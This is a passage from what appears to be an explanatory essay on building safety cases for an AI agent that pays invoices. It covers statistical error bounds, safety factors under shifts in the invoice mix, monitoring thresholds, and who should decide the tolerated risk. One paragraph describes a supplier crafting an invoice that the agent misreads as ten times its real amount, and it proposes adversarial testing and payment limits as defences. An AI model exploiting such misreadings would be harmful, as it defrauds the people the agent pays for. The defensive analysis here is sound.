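| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.30% | yes |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.47% | yes, just |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% | 0.63% | no |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.90% | no |

The agent in the last row may be as good as the one in the first. The claim fails because the company has too little evidence, so it needs more tests, not necessarily a better model. With the same factor of three, 1,800 tests without an error would be enough.

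### Justifying the factor of three

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a developer has measured from the useful claim it wants to make. Here the company has measured "no errors in 3,000 past invoices" and wants to claim "at most 0.3% of future payments will be wrong". It needs a reason to believe that tripling covers the difference.

One good reason would be a limit on how much the mix of invoices can change. Suppose the company sorts invoices into kinds, such as typed, scanned and handwritten. Let pᵢ be the share of kind i in the conditions the tests represent, qᵢ its share in later use, and eᵢ the agent's error rate on that kind. If the error rate on each kind stays the same, the overall rate in later use is

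Σ qᵢeᵢ = Σ (qᵢ/pᵢ) × pᵢeᵢ ≤ (largest qᵢ/pᵢ) × Σ pᵢeᵢ.

The final sum is the error rate under test conditions, which is at most 0.1%. Tripling that bound is therefore enough as long as no kind of invoice becomes more than three times as common as it was in the tests. For example, if scans rise from 5% of invoices to 15%, the overall error rate triples in the worst case, where the agent makes all its errors on scans.

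Software can check this condition by counting each kind of invoice as it arrives. If scans reach 16%, the company can send the excess to a person until it has tested the agent on more scans. A kind that never appeared in the tests has a pᵢ of zero, so no factor can cover it, and the agent should not pay such invoices. If the company can make sure that no kind becomes more than 1.6 times as common as in the tests, it can use 1.6 as a smaller factor, and 1,000 tests without an error are enough, because 1.6 × 0.3% is 0.48%.

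The weak point is the assumption that the error rate on each kind of invoice stays the same, since suppliers redesign their invoices and scanners get dirty. The company could look at earlier releases of the agent and divide each one's error rate in use by its rate in tests. Suppose the highest ratio in eight releases was 2.6. Multiplying the test error rate by three then looks reasonable, but if the next release is comparable with the others, there is a one in nine chance that its ratio will be the highest so far. The company would need 19 earlier releases to reduce that chance to one in 20. If it also expects the mix of invoices to change, it should calculate a separate factor for that and multiply the two.

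A company with no such history may have to choose the factor by judgement, as the early writers of structural codes did, and it should say so in the safety case.

### Completing the entry for a heuristic

No factor covers a dishonest supplier. A plumber already on the list could design an invoice that a person reads as £180 and the agent reads as £1,800. The 3,000 ordinary invoices probably contain nothing like it. The company should hire testers to play the plumber in adaptive attacks, and report how much they stole. It can also add a certified limit that holds any payment more than 20% above the largest the supplier received in the past year. The safety case should state that the 0.3% applies only to honest invoices.

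The *limits of use* follow from the tests, so the agent may pay only invoices of up to £2,000, in English, of the kinds in the sample. For *monitoring*, bookkeepers could check 1,000 randomly chosen payments a month across all customers, and the company could reopen the claim if they find seven or more wrong amounts. With a true error rate of 0.3%, this would happen in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 1%, each month's check would have an 87% chance of finding seven or more.

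The other *triggers for revision* are the four events that should prompt a review of any margin. One is a new version of the model. Another is use outside the tested conditions, which here includes a kind of invoice exceeding its permitted share. When one of these events occurs, the company has to correct the safety case before it relies on the 0.3% again.

### Who should decide the tolerated rate

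At an error rate of 0.5%, a customer who receives 200 invoices a month can expect one wrong payment a month. Many customers might accept that. But if the company has 10,000 such customers, it will make 10,000 wrong payments a month, and some suppliers will go short. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. The standard also varies by technology. They mention a judgement that the public would tolerate only a hundredth of the risk of death from self-driving cars that it would from human drivers.

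Existing performance is a useful starting point for setting requirements. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that uses AI to detect wildfires. One requirement is that it raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. The email company could similarly have experts recheck 3,000 payments that human bookkeepers made last year. If 0.5% were wrong, customers have already been exposed to that error rate. But they may not have known about it, and the agent's mistakes may be larger, so the company should also agree a limit on the money lost.

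The company shouldn't set the rate alone, because it earns more when the agent pays more invoices without help. It could propose 0.5% in its contract, and customers or the insurer could insist on a lower rate. They should settle the figure before anyone sees the test results, since otherwise the company can choose whatever rate its agent has just achieved. Suppliers have no say in the contract and gain little from the agent. Habli and colleagues would consider it unfair for some people to bear only the risks, so the company might promise to correct underpayments within a day and cover any resulting bank charges.

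Meeting the tolerated rate isn't always enough. British safety law generally expects risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the person responsible keeps reducing a risk until the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a simple warning for unusual amounts would halve the errors with almost no expense or effort, the company should add it even though 0.3% is already below the limit.

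A contract can't set the tolerable risk of a catastrophe, because most of the people at risk aren't parties to it. Buhl and colleagues note that where safety cases are part of regulation, the regulator usually sets the objectives. Anthropic likewise writes in its policy that outside bodies would ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, but for now its own executives normally do. A frontier developer that judges its own safety arguments could at least publish the probability of catastrophe it considers tolerable, with its reasons, before it tests its next model.
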